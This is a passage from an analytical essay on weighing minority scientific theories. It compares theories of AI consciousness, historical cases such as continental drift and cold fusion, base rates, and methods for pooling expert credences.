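Beliefs about consciousness could still affect the risk of catastrophe indirectly. In Noema's *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth warns that if people give AI systems rights, they may be unable to turn off those that act against human interests. Correctly believing that AI is not conscious would remove one reason to hesitate before turning a system off. But this effect depends on what people believe, and Orch OR could be true without persuading anybody.

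### The same conclusion without quantum physics

Several better supported theories also imply that ordinary computers are not conscious. *Three reasons why AI is not conscious and perhaps never will be* (Seth, Block and Tononi, 2026), published in *Nature* in October, sets out the case. In *Unconscious by default?*, the neuroscientist Fleming (2026) quotes its conclusion that "silicon-based AI is unlikely to be or become conscious" and summarises its three arguments. The first is that intelligence and consciousness are different, so progress in one is not progress in the other. The second is that there are reasons to doubt *computational functionalism*, the view that running the right program is enough for consciousness. The third is that several theories hold that consciousness depends on what a system is made of or how it is built.

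The three disagree about which physical features matter. Seth connects consciousness with being alive, and thinks experience grows out of the way a brain monitors and regulates the body to keep it going. *Exorcising the Ghost in the Machine* explains the philosopher Ned Block's view that consciousness may require processes below the level of computation, such as the electrochemical signalling of neurons. Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory ties consciousness to a system's physical cause-and-effect structure. On this theory, conventional chips have the wrong structure whatever program they run, but hardware with a different design might have the right one. Seth doesn't rule out conscious machines either, and in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* considers them more plausible if AI becomes more like a brain or a living thing.

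Biological views of consciousness have an advantage over Orch OR because they need no new physics and no long-lived quantum states in warm tissue. The direct evidence for them is weaker than it may seem. Every being that people confidently regard as conscious is alive, but this would be just as true if computation were enough, since until recently only animals could do the relevant computing. The observation therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and barely favors either view. A better argument compares chatbots with AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein shapes. Hardly anyone thinks AlphaFold is conscious, which suggests that people attribute consciousness to chatbots because chatbots talk. This weakens one reason for believing in AI consciousness without showing that biology is necessary.

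Fleming objects that Seth and colleagues define intelligence so broadly, as doing or performing functions, that no test of an AI system could count as evidence of consciousness. Researchers study human consciousness through abilities such as monitoring one's own thoughts, and Fleming sees no reason to reject the same evidence when it comes from machines. Whether those abilities depend on biological details is an open empirical question, and engineers might be able to reproduce those details in silicon.

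When several incompatible theories imply the same conclusion, the probability of each adds to the probability of that conclusion. The table uses invented credences to estimate the chance that no conventional digital computer can be conscious. It rounds Orch OR up to 0.1% and gives computation most of the credence, partly because 70% of AI researchers in a 2024 survey cited in *AI and Consciousness* expected AI to be conscious by 2100.

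| View | Credence | Chance that digital computers can't be conscious | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orch OR | 0.1% | 100% | 0.1% |
| Other views on which biology or physical structure matters | 30% | 90% | 27% |
| The right computation is enough | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Something else | 9.9% | 50% | 5% |
| Total | 100% | | 32% |

The conclusion that digital AI cannot be conscious has a credence of about 32%, over 300 times that of Orch OR. Suppose that, if digital AI can be conscious, there is a 20% chance that people will create conscious systems and mistreat them on a large scale. The risk of such mistreatment is then 68% of 20%, or 13.6%. If an experiment refuted Orch OR, the risk would rise by only about a hundredth of a percentage point. If analysts instead ruled out the other views on which biology or physical structure matters, the risk would rise to 18.6%.

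People disagree about how to act on a figure like this. According to Губайловский's *Три причины, по которым ИИ не обладает сознанием*, a Russian news report on the *Nature* article, some people want to protect AI systems just in case. Seth and colleagues reply that uncertainty is not complete ignorance and that seeing consciousness where there is none would also be a mistake. They worry that concern for AI would divert attention from humans and other animals. Their argument is reasonable if the chance of AI suffering is very small, but a 13.6% risk would be hard to dismiss on those grounds.

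The contributions in the table can be added because the theories exclude one another, but they are not independent pieces of evidence. Orch OR and the views of Seth, Block and Tononi all assume that running the right program is not enough for consciousness. A convincing argument that it *is* enough would refute all four at once, and the 32% would fall almost to zero.

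## Minority theories that were later accepted or rejected

The credences given so far come mostly from each theory's own evidence, and history is a possible check on them. A *base rate* is how often something has happened in comparable past cases. An analyst who knew how often experts had wrongly rejected a theory could use that figure as a starting credence. Nobody has a reliable figure, but the histories of particular theories show what kind of evidence to look for.

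### Three theories that won

In 1912 the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once formed a single landmass and since drifted apart. The coasts of Africa and South America fit together, the same fossils and rock formations appear on both sides of the Atlantic, and ancient glaciers left marks in parts of Africa and India that are now hot. Most geologists thought the continents had always been where they are, and explained the shared fossils by land bridges that had later sunk into the sea.

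The physicist James Trefil points out that Wegener directed a major German research institution and that scientists debated his book, though popular accounts describe him as an outsider whom geologists ignored. According to Works in Progress' *On the origin of continents*, Wegener thought that continents moved through the ocean floor like icebreakers, driven by tidal forces and the Earth's spin. The geophysicist Harold Jeffreys correctly calculated that these forces were far too weak. Critics also attacked his evidence. In a 1922 review, which the Indian oceanographic centre INCOIS reprints in *Criticism of Wegener's continental drift*, Philip Lake called Wegener "blind to every fact and argument that tells against it". Wegener also relied on longitude readings that implied Greenland was moving away from Europe by tens of metres a year, roughly a thousand times the true rate.

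Historians disagree about how reasonable it was to reject continental drift. Naomi Oreskes, whose book is discussed in Times Higher Education's *The shifting fortunes of drift*, does not accept that geologists rejected drift because it lacked a mechanism. By about 1930, Arthur Holmes had suggested a better mechanism than Wegener's, in which heat slowly churns the rock beneath the continents. *American Intransigence* (2007) argues that the papers against Wegener at a 1926 symposium were too weak to justify rejecting every theory of moving continents.

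The decisive evidence came from magnetism. Rocks record the direction of the Earth's magnetic field when they form. In the 1950s, rocks from Europe and North America gave different paths for the magnetic pole over time, but the two paths would roughly coincide if the Atlantic had once been closed. In 1963 Frederick Vine and Drummond Matthews pointed out that if new sea floor forms at mid-ocean ridges and spreads outwards, reversals of the magnetic field should leave matching magnetic stripes on either side. Surveys had found clear, symmetrical stripes by 1966, and most geologists accepted moving continents by about 1967, 55 years after Wegener's proposal. They did not accept his whole theory, and Fano and Macchia note in *Robustness and The Rejection of Wegener's Continental Drift in the Thirties* that plate tectonics is quite different from what he proposed.

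In the early 1980s, most doctors thought acid and stress caused stomach ulcers, but two Australians, Robin Warren and Barry Marshall, blamed a bacterium, *Helicobacter pylori*. In 1984 they reported curved bacteria in 58 of 100 patients, including all 13 with ulcers of the duodenum (the first part of the intestine) and 18 of the 22 with stomach ulcers. Many doctors doubted that bacteria could live in stomach acid. A better objection was that the bacteria might have settled in already damaged tissue, especially since most people who carry them never get an ulcer.

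Marshall drank a culture of the bacteria and developed an inflamed stomach, but not an ulcer, so his famous experiment left open whether the bacteria cause ulcers. Clinical trials settled the question. In an Austrian trial in 1993, duodenal ulcers came back within a year in 8% of the patients who received antibiotics and 86% of those who did not. In 1994, about eleven years after Warren and Marshall's first reports, an expert panel of the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for infected patients with ulcers.

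The prion theory took slightly longer to be accepted. Scrapie is a fatal brain disease of sheep, and in the 1960s researchers found that it stayed infectious after doses of radiation that should have destroyed any genes. In 1982 the American neurologist Stanley Prusiner proposed that the infectious agent, which he called a *prion*, consisted only of protein. Viruses and bacteria need genes to multiply, so biologists asked how a protein could copy itself. They also pointed out that scrapie has distinct strains that stay the same as they pass from animal to animal, which looks like genetic inheritance.

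A prion turned out to be a misfolded version of a protein that healthy brains also make, and it causes normal copies to misfold. Different misfolded shapes account for the different strains. In 1993 researchers reported that mice without the gene for this protein did not get scrapie. Prusiner won a Nobel Prize in 1997, fifteen years after his proposal, though some experts still suspected a hidden virus. That view became much harder to defend after laboratories made infectious prions from protein produced in bacteria.

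### Three theories that lost

In March 1989 Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons, two chemists at the University of Utah, announced that they had achieved nuclear fusion in a jar. They had passed an electric current through heavy water, using a palladium electrode, and measured more heat than they thought chemistry could explain. Physicists replied that atomic nuclei repel each other far too strongly to fuse at room temperature. Their more damaging objection was that ordinary fusion of heavy hydrogen releases about a trillion neutrons a second for every watt of heat, which would have killed the experimenters.

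Some laboratories at first reported that they had reproduced cold fusion, but one of them, Georgia Tech, withdrew its claim within days because its neutron detector had been reacting to heat. Groups at MIT, Caltech and Britain's Harwell laboratory found neither the excess heat nor the radiation. In November 1989, eight months after the announcement, a US Department of Energy panel found no convincing evidence of fusion. A Google-funded team tried again decades later and also found none.

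In 1962 the Soviet chemist Nikolai Fedyakin noticed an odd liquid, later called polywater, condensing in very thin glass tubes. Boris Derjaguin, a leading chemist in Moscow, took up the work and reported a form of water that was denser and thicker than usual, with different freezing and boiling points. Laboratories in Britain and the United States made it too. In 1969 American researchers measured an infrared spectrum that matched no known substance and suggested that the water molecules had linked into a polymer. Theorists soon calculated a structure that could hold such a polymer together.

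Sceptics suspected that polywater was contaminated, which was hard to check because the tubes produced so little of it. As researchers used cleaner tubes, the effect faded. Denis Rousseau of Bell Labs found that sweat wrung from his shirt after a game of handball had a spectrum much like polywater's. In 1973 Derjaguin conceded that impurities explained the results.

The last case comes from the Gran Sasso laboratory, which also hosted the search for radiation from quantum collapse. In September 2011 the OPERA team there reported that neutrinos from CERN, 730 kilometres away, were arriving about 60 nanoseconds sooner than light would have, with a stated uncertainty of only about 10 nanoseconds. The team asked other physicists to look for a mistake because the result contradicted Einstein's theory of relativity. The result also fitted badly with observations of a supernova in 1987. At the speed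 OPERA reported, the supernova's neutrinos should have reached Earth about four years before its light. They arrived only about three hours before it, as expected, because light takes longer to escape from an exploding star. A defender of the result could reply only that the supernova's neutrinos had much less energy than OPERA's.

OPERA repeated the measurement with shorter pulses of neutrinos and got the same faster-than-light result, because the fault was in its timing system. In February 2012 the team found a badly connected fibre-optic cable. In March, six months after OPERA announced the anomaly, another detector in the same laboratory, ICARUS, reported neutrinos travelling at about the speed of light.

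### What separated the winners from the losers

| Theory | Independent confirmation | Effect under better measurement | Mechanism | Main objection | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continental drift | Yes, by several methods | Clearer, though much slower than Wegener thought | First one wrong, better one later | Evidence and mechanism | 55 years |
| Bacteria in ulcers | Yes | Clearer | Found gradually | Mostly evidence | 11 years |
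| Prions | Yes | Clearer in purer samples | Found gradually | Mostly mechanism | 15 years |
| Cold fusion | Some reports, many failures | Shrank | None | Evidence and mechanism | 8 months |
| Polywater | Many reports with the same fault | Shrank in cleaner samples | Proposed, then withdrawn | Evidence | 11 years |
| Faster neutrinos | None | Vanished | None | Evidence and mechanism | 6 months |

The best sign that a minority theory was right was confirmation by researchers who could not have made the same mistake. Several laboratories reported making polywater, but their tubes were contaminated just as the original ones were. Continental drift was supported by evidence from fossils, rocks and magnetism, and a mistake about the fossils would not explain the magnetic stripes on the sea floor.

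How the effect changed as measurements improved was nearly as good a guide. Prusiner's samples became more infectious as his team purified them, and the team found no genes in them, whereas polywater became ordinary water when chemists purified it.

Having a mechanism helped much less. Polywater had a published theoretical structure in 1970, while the mechanism proposed for continental drift in 1920 was plainly wrong. Critics raised objections about mechanism against both theories that were later accepted and theories that were later rejected. Objections about evidence did more damage when they concerned a specific, checkable error, such as dirty tubes in polywater experiments or missing neutrons in cold fusion. Warren and Marshall also faced a specific objection, that the bacteria came after the ulcers, but their theory passed the test.

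People at the time could see most of this. By the summer of 1989, anyone could count the laboratories that had failed to reproduce cold fusion. But people could not know whether someone would later find a mechanism for a theory that lacked one. A careful geologist in 1930 therefore had good reason to reject Wegener's claim that continents push through the ocean floor, but not to dismiss the idea that continents move. After the magnetic results of the 1950s, geologists should have taken that idea very seriously.

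How quickly a theory is confirmed is a poor guide by itself to whether it is correct, because some claims are easier to test than others. A tabletop result is doubtful if hardly anyone can repeat it within a year, but a theory about the sea floor may go unconfirmed for forty years only because nobody can survey the sea floor.

### Why history gives no simple base rate

These six cases are famous, and their outcomes were known before the comparison began, so they offer some evidence about which features matter but not about how often minority theories succeed. Popular lists are worse; Quartz's *Scientific discoveries rejected before proven right*, for example, contains only successes.

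Minority theories that were later accepted often met less resistance than popular accounts suggest. In Slate Star Codex's *Learning To Love Scientific Consensus* (2017), the blogger Scott Alexander checked the first ten entries on a viral list of ridiculed scientists who turned out to be right. Only about a third fitted that description. One was the geologist J Harlen Bretz, who was scorned for decades for claiming that a gigantic flood had carved part of Washington state. Most of the others had faced only brief doubt or belonged to sizeable minorities. Recognition took perhaps ten years on average, and very rarely as long as thirty.

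Calculating a base rate also requires a count of the theories that failed, and nobody keeps one. Suppose historians agreed on 30 theories that experts had rejected and later accepted. The success rate would be 10% if qualified people had proposed 300 theories that experts rejected, but 0.1% if they had proposed 30,000. Both totals are made up, and it would be hard to show that either was wrong.

Choosing a *reference class*, the set of cases used for comparison, causes a similar problem. A defender of Orch OR can compare it with other theories from Nobel laureates, since Penrose won the physics prize in 2020. A critic can compare it with earlier attempts to explain the mind with whatever physics was new at the time. Neither class is obviously wrong, and they would lead to very different starting credences.

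### What researchers have counted

Medicine has the best counts, because trials test established practices directly. In *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019) found 396 *medical reversals*, in which a practice turned out to be no better than an older or lesser one, among 3,017 trials. That is 13% of all the trials, but 1,373 of them tested new practices and so could not produce reversals. Among the other 1,644, the rate was 24%. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* reports a lower rate for cancer medicine, with 64 reversals among 495 trials of established practices, or 13%.

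Researchers tend to test practices they already doubt, and leading journals may prefer surprising results, so these figures do not mean that a quarter of medicine is wrong. Many of the practices had also become common without a good trial. Systematic reviews confirmed only 53% of the 396 reversals, while the rest had inconclusive reviews or none. A medical practice is also much narrower than a scientific theory, so a trial can show that a drug doesn't help a certain group of patients without casting doubt on anyone's view of how the body works.

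Studies of citations measure neglect instead of rejection. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, searched 22 million papers for "sleeping beauties", which attract little notice for years and then become popular. For each paper, they drew a straight line $\ell_t$ from its citations in the year of publication to its citations in its best year, $t_m$, and compared the line with the actual citations $c_t$ in each year:

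$$B = \sum_{t=0}^{t_m} \frac{\ell_t - c_t}{\max(1, c_t)}.$$

A paper whose citations rise steadily to their peak has a $B$ of zero. One with no citations until the tenth year after publication, when it receives 20, has a $B$ of 90. Ke and colleagues found no gap in $B$ values between ordinary papers and sleeping beauties. They also found that many papers became influential more than 50 years after publication.

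This does not establish a high rate of vindication. Many of the most extreme cases became important in a different discipline, so their first readers may have found them irrelevant rather than wrong. The data also exclude the most neglected papers, those that nobody ever cited. *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (van Raan, 2015) summarises earlier work which found that the chance of waking after a deep sleep falls steeply as the sleep gets longer.

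The closest thing to a fair sample of whole theories comes from the philosopher Moti Mizrahi. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science*, he collected 124 theories from various sources and picked 40 at random. Scientists still accepted 72% of them, had abandoned 15%, and were debating 12%. Random selection is better than choosing famous examples, but surviving theories are probably more likely to appear in the sources, and scientists may later reject a theory they accept today.

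Complete reversals of a field seem to be rare. Scientific American's *What Happens When an Entire Generation of Scientists Changes Its Mind* argues that they happen mainly in young fields that are only beginning to test their assumptions, or when institutions speak too confidently under political pressure. It says particle physics has arguably had none since 1957. AI research is both young and politically charged, so agreement among its experts deserves less trust than agreement among particle physicists. AI has already had one partial reversal. Enthusiasm for perceptrons, which are simple learning machines, collapsed after a critical book in 1969, but today's language models use neural networks descended from them.

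### Will today's consensus fall too?

Some philosophers argue that since many successful theories of the past turned out to be false, today's successful theories are probably false too. This argument is called the *pessimistic induction*. *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (Laudan, 1981) lists a dozen such past theories, including the theory that burning releases a substance called phlogiston and the theory that light travels through an invisible ether. The ether theory had passed a severe test. In 1818 Siméon Poisson showed that Augustin Fresnel's version of it implied a bright spot in the centre of a round object's shadow. Poisson meant this as an objection, but François Arago looked for the spot and found it. Laudan guessed that for every successful theory whose central objects we still believe in, there were half a dozen whose central objects we no longer believe in.

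Laudan did not get that ratio from a count, and he picked his examples because they suited his argument. The philosopher Peter Lewis also pointed out that most successful theories can be false even when success is strong evidence of truth. Suppose that only 1 theory in 50 is true, that true theories always succeed, and that false ones succeed 5% of the time. The chance that a successful theory is true is then $0.02/(0.02 + 0.98 \times 0.05)$, or 29%. Success has raised the probability from 2% to 29%, but most successful theories are still false. A history full of successful but false theories may therefore show only that true theories used to be rare.

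Ludwig Fahrbach argues that the abandoned theories come from a small, early part of science. Scientific output has doubled every 15 to 20 years, so the first 5% of all scientific work covers most of the period that pessimists draw on, and the best theories of the last 50 to 80 years have hardly changed. Brad Wray replies that someone could have said the same in 1950 or 1890 and been wrong. Wray's reply is good against an argument from quantity alone, but it does not address the quality of the evidence. General relativity, for example, has passed tests that nobody could have applied to the crystal spheres of ancient astronomy.

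The philosopher Kyle Stanford offers a different induction, based on *unconceived alternatives*. Scientists have repeatedly accepted the best theory they could think of, and someone later thought of another that explained the same evidence at least as well. He concludes that today's scientists are probably also missing alternatives. His argument is strongest in areas where evidence is limited and researchers have explored few options, so it applies more to the study of consciousness than to chemistry.

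Vickers (2022), in *What is future-proof science?*, argues that a claim will last if the relevant scientific community is large, international and diverse, and at least 95% of it would call the claim a scientific fact. He says no claim meeting these conditions has ever been overturned. According to Branch's (2024) review of *Identifying Future-Proof Science*, Vickers says the old belief in fixed continents met neither condition. Vickers has a weaker reply about classical physics, which physicists accepted almost unanimously before relativity and quantum mechanics. He says the community was not diverse because about 99% of its members were men. As Branch points out, the condition is supposed to concern diversity of perspectives, which Vickers never defines. Without a definition, a defender can answer any counterexample by saying that the community was not diverse enough.

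The number of cases matters too. Suppose a consensus of this kind has a 1% chance of being wrong. The chance of finding no failures in 100 independent cases would be $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, so a perfect record could easily occur. It would take about 300 cases without a failure to make a 1% rate look unlikely.

The 95% threshold is also hard to meet. Durham University's *Professor Peter Vickers uncovers new method to measure global scientific consensus* (2024) reports a survey in which 93.2% of 6,807 scientists agreed that COVID-19 is caused by a virus. That falls short of the threshold, though the survey included physicists and others outside the relevant field. A confident official statement is much weaker evidence than a consensus that passes Vickers's test. In March 2020, the World Health Organization (WHO) declared it a "FACT" that COVID-19 was not airborne, but specialists in airborne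 particles disagreed from the start. The WHO had reversed its position by the end of 2021.

Vickers's argument is convincing for claims like the double-helix structure of DNA, and a theory that contradicts such a claim deserves almost no credence. But the argument gives little support to the majority view in the three AI cases, because no survey has found that 95% of the relevant experts consider it a fact that AI progress will be smooth, that thought is computable, or that consciousness needs no quantum physics.

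### When a consensus falls, who gains?

Past mistakes by experts, which defenders of minority theories often cite, show that the majority may be wrong but not that a particular rival is right. Doctors once blamed malaria on bad air. When that theory failed, many followers of Louis Pasteur were sure that the cause was a bacterium, and they sneered at Alphonse Laveran, who had correctly blamed a different kind of microbe that he saw in patients' blood. Similarly, plate tectonics replaced both the belief in fixed continents and some geologists' rival theory that the continents had separated because the Earth was expanding.

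Medical reversals often provide evidence against a treatment without showing what would work instead. In one trial of about 2,500 stroke patients, for example, compression stockings did not reduce blood clots in the leg, which occurred in about 10% of patients with or without them.

The invented credences for theories of consciousness illustrate this. If someone refuted the view that the right computation is enough for consciousness, which had 60%, the remaining credences would grow in proportion. Orch OR would rise from 0.1% to only 0.25%, while the other biological and physical views would rise from 30% to 75%. If Stanford is right about unconceived alternatives, the 9.9% left for "something else" should have been larger from the start.

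### From a base rate to a credence

An analyst can still use a rough base rate if the analysis states how uncertain it is. In a hypothetical example, 1 in 100 comparable minority theories is true, and an independent team would confirm a theory's main prediction 80% of the time if the theory is true and 10% of the time if it is false. A confirmation then has a likelihood ratio of 8, which raises the odds that the theory is true from 1:99 to 8:99, a probability of about 7.5%.

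The result depends heavily on whether the teams are independent. If the second team uses the same contaminated tubes or faulty clock, a false theory might pass 50% of the time. The likelihood ratio is then only 1.6, and the credence rises to 1.6%. If a second independent team also succeeds, the credence rises from 7.5% to about 39%.

A failed replication also counts as evidence, with a likelihood ratio of $0.2/0.9$, or about 0.22. One success and four failures would lower the credence from 1% to about 0.02%. An analyst who hears only about the success would have a credence of 7.5%, nearly 400 times too high. *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* shows with a mathematical model how selective publication can turn false claims into accepted facts. Enthusiasts for a minority theory can introduce the same bias when they collect only favourable results.

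The base rate matters just as much. With the same single success, a base rate of 1 in 1,000 gives a credence of 0.8%, while 1 in 10 gives 47%. Historians cannot confidently choose between these rates, so an analyst should report a range and spend more effort on the theory's own evidence.

### How the three AI theories compare

There is a plausible mechanism for a sudden jump in AI capability, but no one has yet observed a jump as large as the theory requires. The closest candidate in recent data disappeared when METR improved its measurement by including unreleased models. This is weak evidence against the theory, because the theory concerns a future event that could follow years of smooth progress and that no laboratory can replicate in advance.

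The theory that human thought is non-computable does not closely resemble any of the six historical cases, because it rests on a philosophical argument instead of an observed effect. Critics object to the argument's premises as well as to the theory's lack of a mechanism. Lucas published his argument in 1961, and 65 years of debate have not persuaded most logicians, whereas Wegener's theory was accepted once geologists could survey the sea floor. The strong version of the theory made a testable prediction, that computers would remain poor at mathematical discovery, but the gap between computers and human mathematicians has shrunk as AI has improved.

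Orch OR looks most like the historical cases, and its defenders could point out that Wegener's critics also had calculations showing that his mechanism was impossible. But drift could survive the loss of its mechanism because the claim that continents move did not depend on what moves them, whereas Orch OR is itself a claim about mechanism. If microtubules cannot stay coherent for long enough, the theory has no distinctive claim left for later evidence to support. Researchers have broadly repeated the rat experiment in mice, but ordinary biology could explain both results. Orch OR still lacks a successful prediction that would be very surprising if the theory were false, which the magnetic stripes provided for drift.

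## Asking experts how plausible rival theories are

Because there is no reliable historical base rate for how often minority theories turn out to be right, analysts often ask experts how plausible they find them. *Expert elicitation*, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities from experts, works best when the experts roughly agree or when someone can soon check who was right. Minority theories usually meet neither condition.

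### The Digital Consciousness Model

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, used expert elicitation to estimate how likely it is that AI systems are conscious. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (Shiller, Duffy and colleagues, 2026) describes a statistical model with three layers. The bottom layer has 206 *indicators*, fairly specific facts about a system, such as whether it is made of carbon or how well it solves a certain kind of visual puzzle. The middle layer has 20 *features*, such as attention, intelligence and similarity to living things. The top layer has 13 *stances*, each a view about which features are evidence of consciousness. Some stances are scientific theories, such as global workspace theory, where the evidence is a central store of information that many specialised processes can use. Others are informal, such as the view that a system is probably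 conscious if talking to it feels like talking to a person.

Under each stance, every system starts with a 1/6 probability of being conscious, or odds of 1 to 5. The team then judged how strongly each feature should count under each stance. If a feature is moderately rare in unconscious systems and moderately more common in conscious ones, its presence multiplies the odds by about 2.4, raising the probability from 17% to 32%, and its absence multiplies them by 0.55, lowering the probability to 10%. For the strongest kind of evidence, the feature's presence multiplies the odds by 45, raising the probability to 90%.

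Sixteen experts estimated how likely the language models of 2024 were to have each indicator, though only six of them answered every question. Two experts did the same for chickens. The team supplied its own answers for humans and for ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. Thirteen experts on consciousness rated the plausibility of each stance from 0 to 10, and the team weighted each stance by its share of the total.

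| System | Range across stances | Combined, equal weights | Combined, expert weights | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 60% to 96% | 85% | 85% | 28 |
| Chickens | 20% to 82% | 47% | 49% | 4.6 |
| 2024 language models | 2% to 57% | 8% | 8% | 0.43 |
| ELIZA | 3% at most | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.05 |

The evidence lowered the probability that language models are conscious from 17% to 8%. In the same model, the evidence against ELIZA being conscious was much stronger. The published likelihood ratio for ELIZA seems to come from rounding its probability of being conscious from 0.6% up to 1%. Without the rounding, the ratio would be about 0.03.

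The evidence favoured consciousness in language models under only four stances. The highest figure, 57%, came from the stance based on complex thinking. The stance based on resemblance to human information processing gave one of the lowest figures, because language models work so differently from brains. So even someone who thinks the right computation is enough for consciousness can doubt that these models carry it out.

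These results are for systems such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. In August 2026, *The Economist* used the same model with newer data and a new calibration process, both from a version that Shiller and colleagues describe as forthcoming. For comparison, *Digital Minds in 2025* reports a survey in which most experts put the probability of conscious AI existing in 2025 at 4.5% or higher.

Shiller and colleagues do not endorse the 8% figure, because it depends heavily on the starting probability. They chose 1/6 partly because it makes the differences between systems easy to see. If the likelihood ratio stayed at 0.43, a starting probability of 10% would fall to about 5%, 50% to 30%, and 90% to about 80%. They are more confident in the direction of the evidence and the ranking of the systems, which held for every starting probability they tried.

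Averaging across stances does not guarantee this. Suppose some evidence has a likelihood ratio of 10 under one stance and 0.1 under another, and the two have equal weight. From a starting probability of consciousness of 1/6, the stances reach 67% and 2%, an average of 34%, so the evidence seems to favour consciousness. From 90%, they reach 99% and 47%, an average of 73%, so the same evidence seems to count against consciousness.

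The results also depend on the scale the team used for the strength of evidence. When the team replaced its nine levels with five, the probability that humans are conscious under global workspace theory fell from about 80% to about 40%. The evidence still pointed in the same direction for each system, but a theory that gives humans a 40% chance of being conscious is hard to use for judging other systems.

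### Why the experts' weights changed so little

The 13 experts disagreed sharply. One gave the computational stance a 10 and the biological stance a 0, while another gave them 0 and 9. But these differences mostly cancelled out in the average ratings, which were 5.9 and 5.5. When the team turned the averages into weights, every stance got between 3% and 11%, compared with 7.7% under equal weighting.

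For language models, the result depends mainly on how much weight goes to the four stances that the evidence favoured. Those stances had 30.8% of the total weight under equal weighting and 30.0% under the experts' ratings, so using the ratings could hardly change the result.

The published 8% also obscures some of the disagreement, because it is the median of the model's runs, but the law of total probability requires the mean. One stance gives 57%, three others give more than 16.7%, and the remaining nine give at least 2%, so with the experts' weights the mean must be at least 10%. How high a minority stance's figure is hardly affects the median, which makes the median a poor summary of how much such a stance matters.

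A scale from 0 to 10 is also too coarse for very small credences. The average ratings add up to about 55, so a single point is worth nearly 2% of the total. An expert who wants to give a theory 0.1% has to choose between nearly 2% and zero. Five of the 13 experts gave a zero to the stance that connects consciousness with electromagnetic fields, yet it received a weight of 3%.

None of the 13 stances involves quantum physics. Shiller and colleagues list quantum theories such as Orch OR among possible additions, along with panpsychism, the view that some form of mind is present throughout matter. If a quantum stance received the same average rating as the one about electromagnetic fields, it would have a weight of about 3%, about thirty times the 0.1% used for Orch OR above. At that weight, a theory on which ordinary computers can't be conscious would lower the estimate only from 8% to 7.8%,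 while a version of panpsychism on which every computer is conscious would raise it to 10.8%.

The team also considered reserving some weight for a theory that nobody has thought of yet. They decided against it because they could not say how probable such a theory was or what it would imply about AI. This is understandable, but it gives the theory a weight of zero. One reader who commented on *Introduction to the Digital Consciousness Model (DCM)*, the team's own summary, distrusted all the current theories. The team suggested that a future version could include a stance called "Theoretical Scepticism", under which no feature counts for much, so the probability stays close to where it started. Giving this stance a weight of 20% would raise the estimate from 8% to about 10%.

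Another reader objected that people choose weights without checking what those weights imply. Suppose a class of seven-year-olds votes on whether gravity weakens with the 2nd, 20th or 200th power of distance, and the options get 60%, 20% and 20% of the votes. The average exponent, weighted by votes, is 45.2, which is absurd. The reader argued that people rarely give any option less than a tenth of an equal share, even when the evidence against it is overwhelming.

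The gravity example exaggerates the danger for probabilities, which can't exceed 100%. A worthless theory with a weight of 3% can add at most three percentage points to an estimate, though that is still a huge error if the estimate should have been one in a million. Derek Shiller replied that the team wanted a result that people with different views could accept, so he had not pushed for extra weight on the stance he favours. The team compared some of the model's results with common sense, and would probably have reconsidered the starting probability if the figures for humans, chickens and ELIZA had all been implausible. The team had no such check for language models.

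### Two ways of combining experts

Suppose that twelve experts give a theory a credence of 0.1% and a thirteenth gives it 50%. *Linear pooling*, which takes the weighted average of the probabilities, gives 3.9% if the experts have equal weights. A common alternative takes the geometric mean of the odds and gives 0.17%. If expert $i$ has credence $p_i$ and weight $w_i$, and the weights add up to 1, the two rules are

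$$p_{\text{linear}} = \sum_i w_i\,p_i, \qquad \frac{p_{\text{geo}}}{1-p_{\text{geo}}} = \prod_i \left(\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\right)^{w_i}.$$

The choice of pooling rule matters most when the consensus risk is tiny. If that risk is one in a million and the theory implies a risk of 10%, linear pooling gives a total risk of about 0.39%, more than twenty times the 0.017% that the geometric rule gives.

Linear pooling makes sense if the experts use different models and the analyst thinks one of the models is right but doesn't know which. The thirteenth expert then has a 1 in 13 chance of having the right model, and the average applies the law of total probability to experts instead of theories. The geometric rule makes more sense if all thirteen have seen the same evidence and differ because each has misjudged its strength by some random factor. An expert who is wrong by a factor of a thousand then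 shouldn't dominate the result.

The rules also respond differently to new evidence. Suppose everyone accepts a finding that supports the theory with a likelihood ratio of 10. The twelve experts go from 0.1% to 1%, and the thirteenth goes from 50% to 91%. The average of the new credences is 7.9%. But an analyst who averages the old credences to get 3.9%, and then updates on the finding, gets 29%. The two answers would agree only if the analyst also gave more weight to the thirteenth expert, who had thought the finding much more likely than the others did. The geometric rule gives 1.7% in either order.

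Both rules handle extreme estimates badly. Under linear pooling, the thirteenth expert's estimate alone keeps the result above 3.8%, even if the other twelve say one in a billion. The geometric rule gives zero if any expert says zero, so five zeros would have removed the electromagnetic stance from the consciousness model.

Both rules also assume that the experts have largely the same evidence. If each of the twelve had started at 1% and reached 0.1% through a separate experiment, the analyst should multiply their likelihood ratios, which would give a credence of around one in a trillion even with the thirteenth expert included. Multiplying is seldom appropriate for a scientific theory, because most of the experts have read the same papers.

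No formula of this kind can show whether the thirteenth expert has found a mistake in everyone else's calculation or made a mistake of their own. Earthquake analysts call such a person an *outlier expert* and ask the others to examine the person's reasons before they decide on a weight.

Many risk studies pool expert estimates linearly. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) asked nine cybersecurity experts how much AI would help attackers, and mixed random draws from each expert's range of estimates. The experts differed greatly in how confident they were, and in a mixture like this, one expert with a very wide range can supply most of the extreme outcomes. The team also used language models as simulated experts. The models' probability estimates were close to the human ones, but were less uncertain and gave a lower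 total risk. Adding many simulated experts to a panel could therefore make its result look more certain than it is.

### Weighting experts by their record

The risk analyst Roger Cooke developed a method that gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions. The questions come from the experts' own field, and the analyst knows or will soon know the answers, but the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives a middle estimate and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. Cooke then calculates roughly how likely it is that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance.

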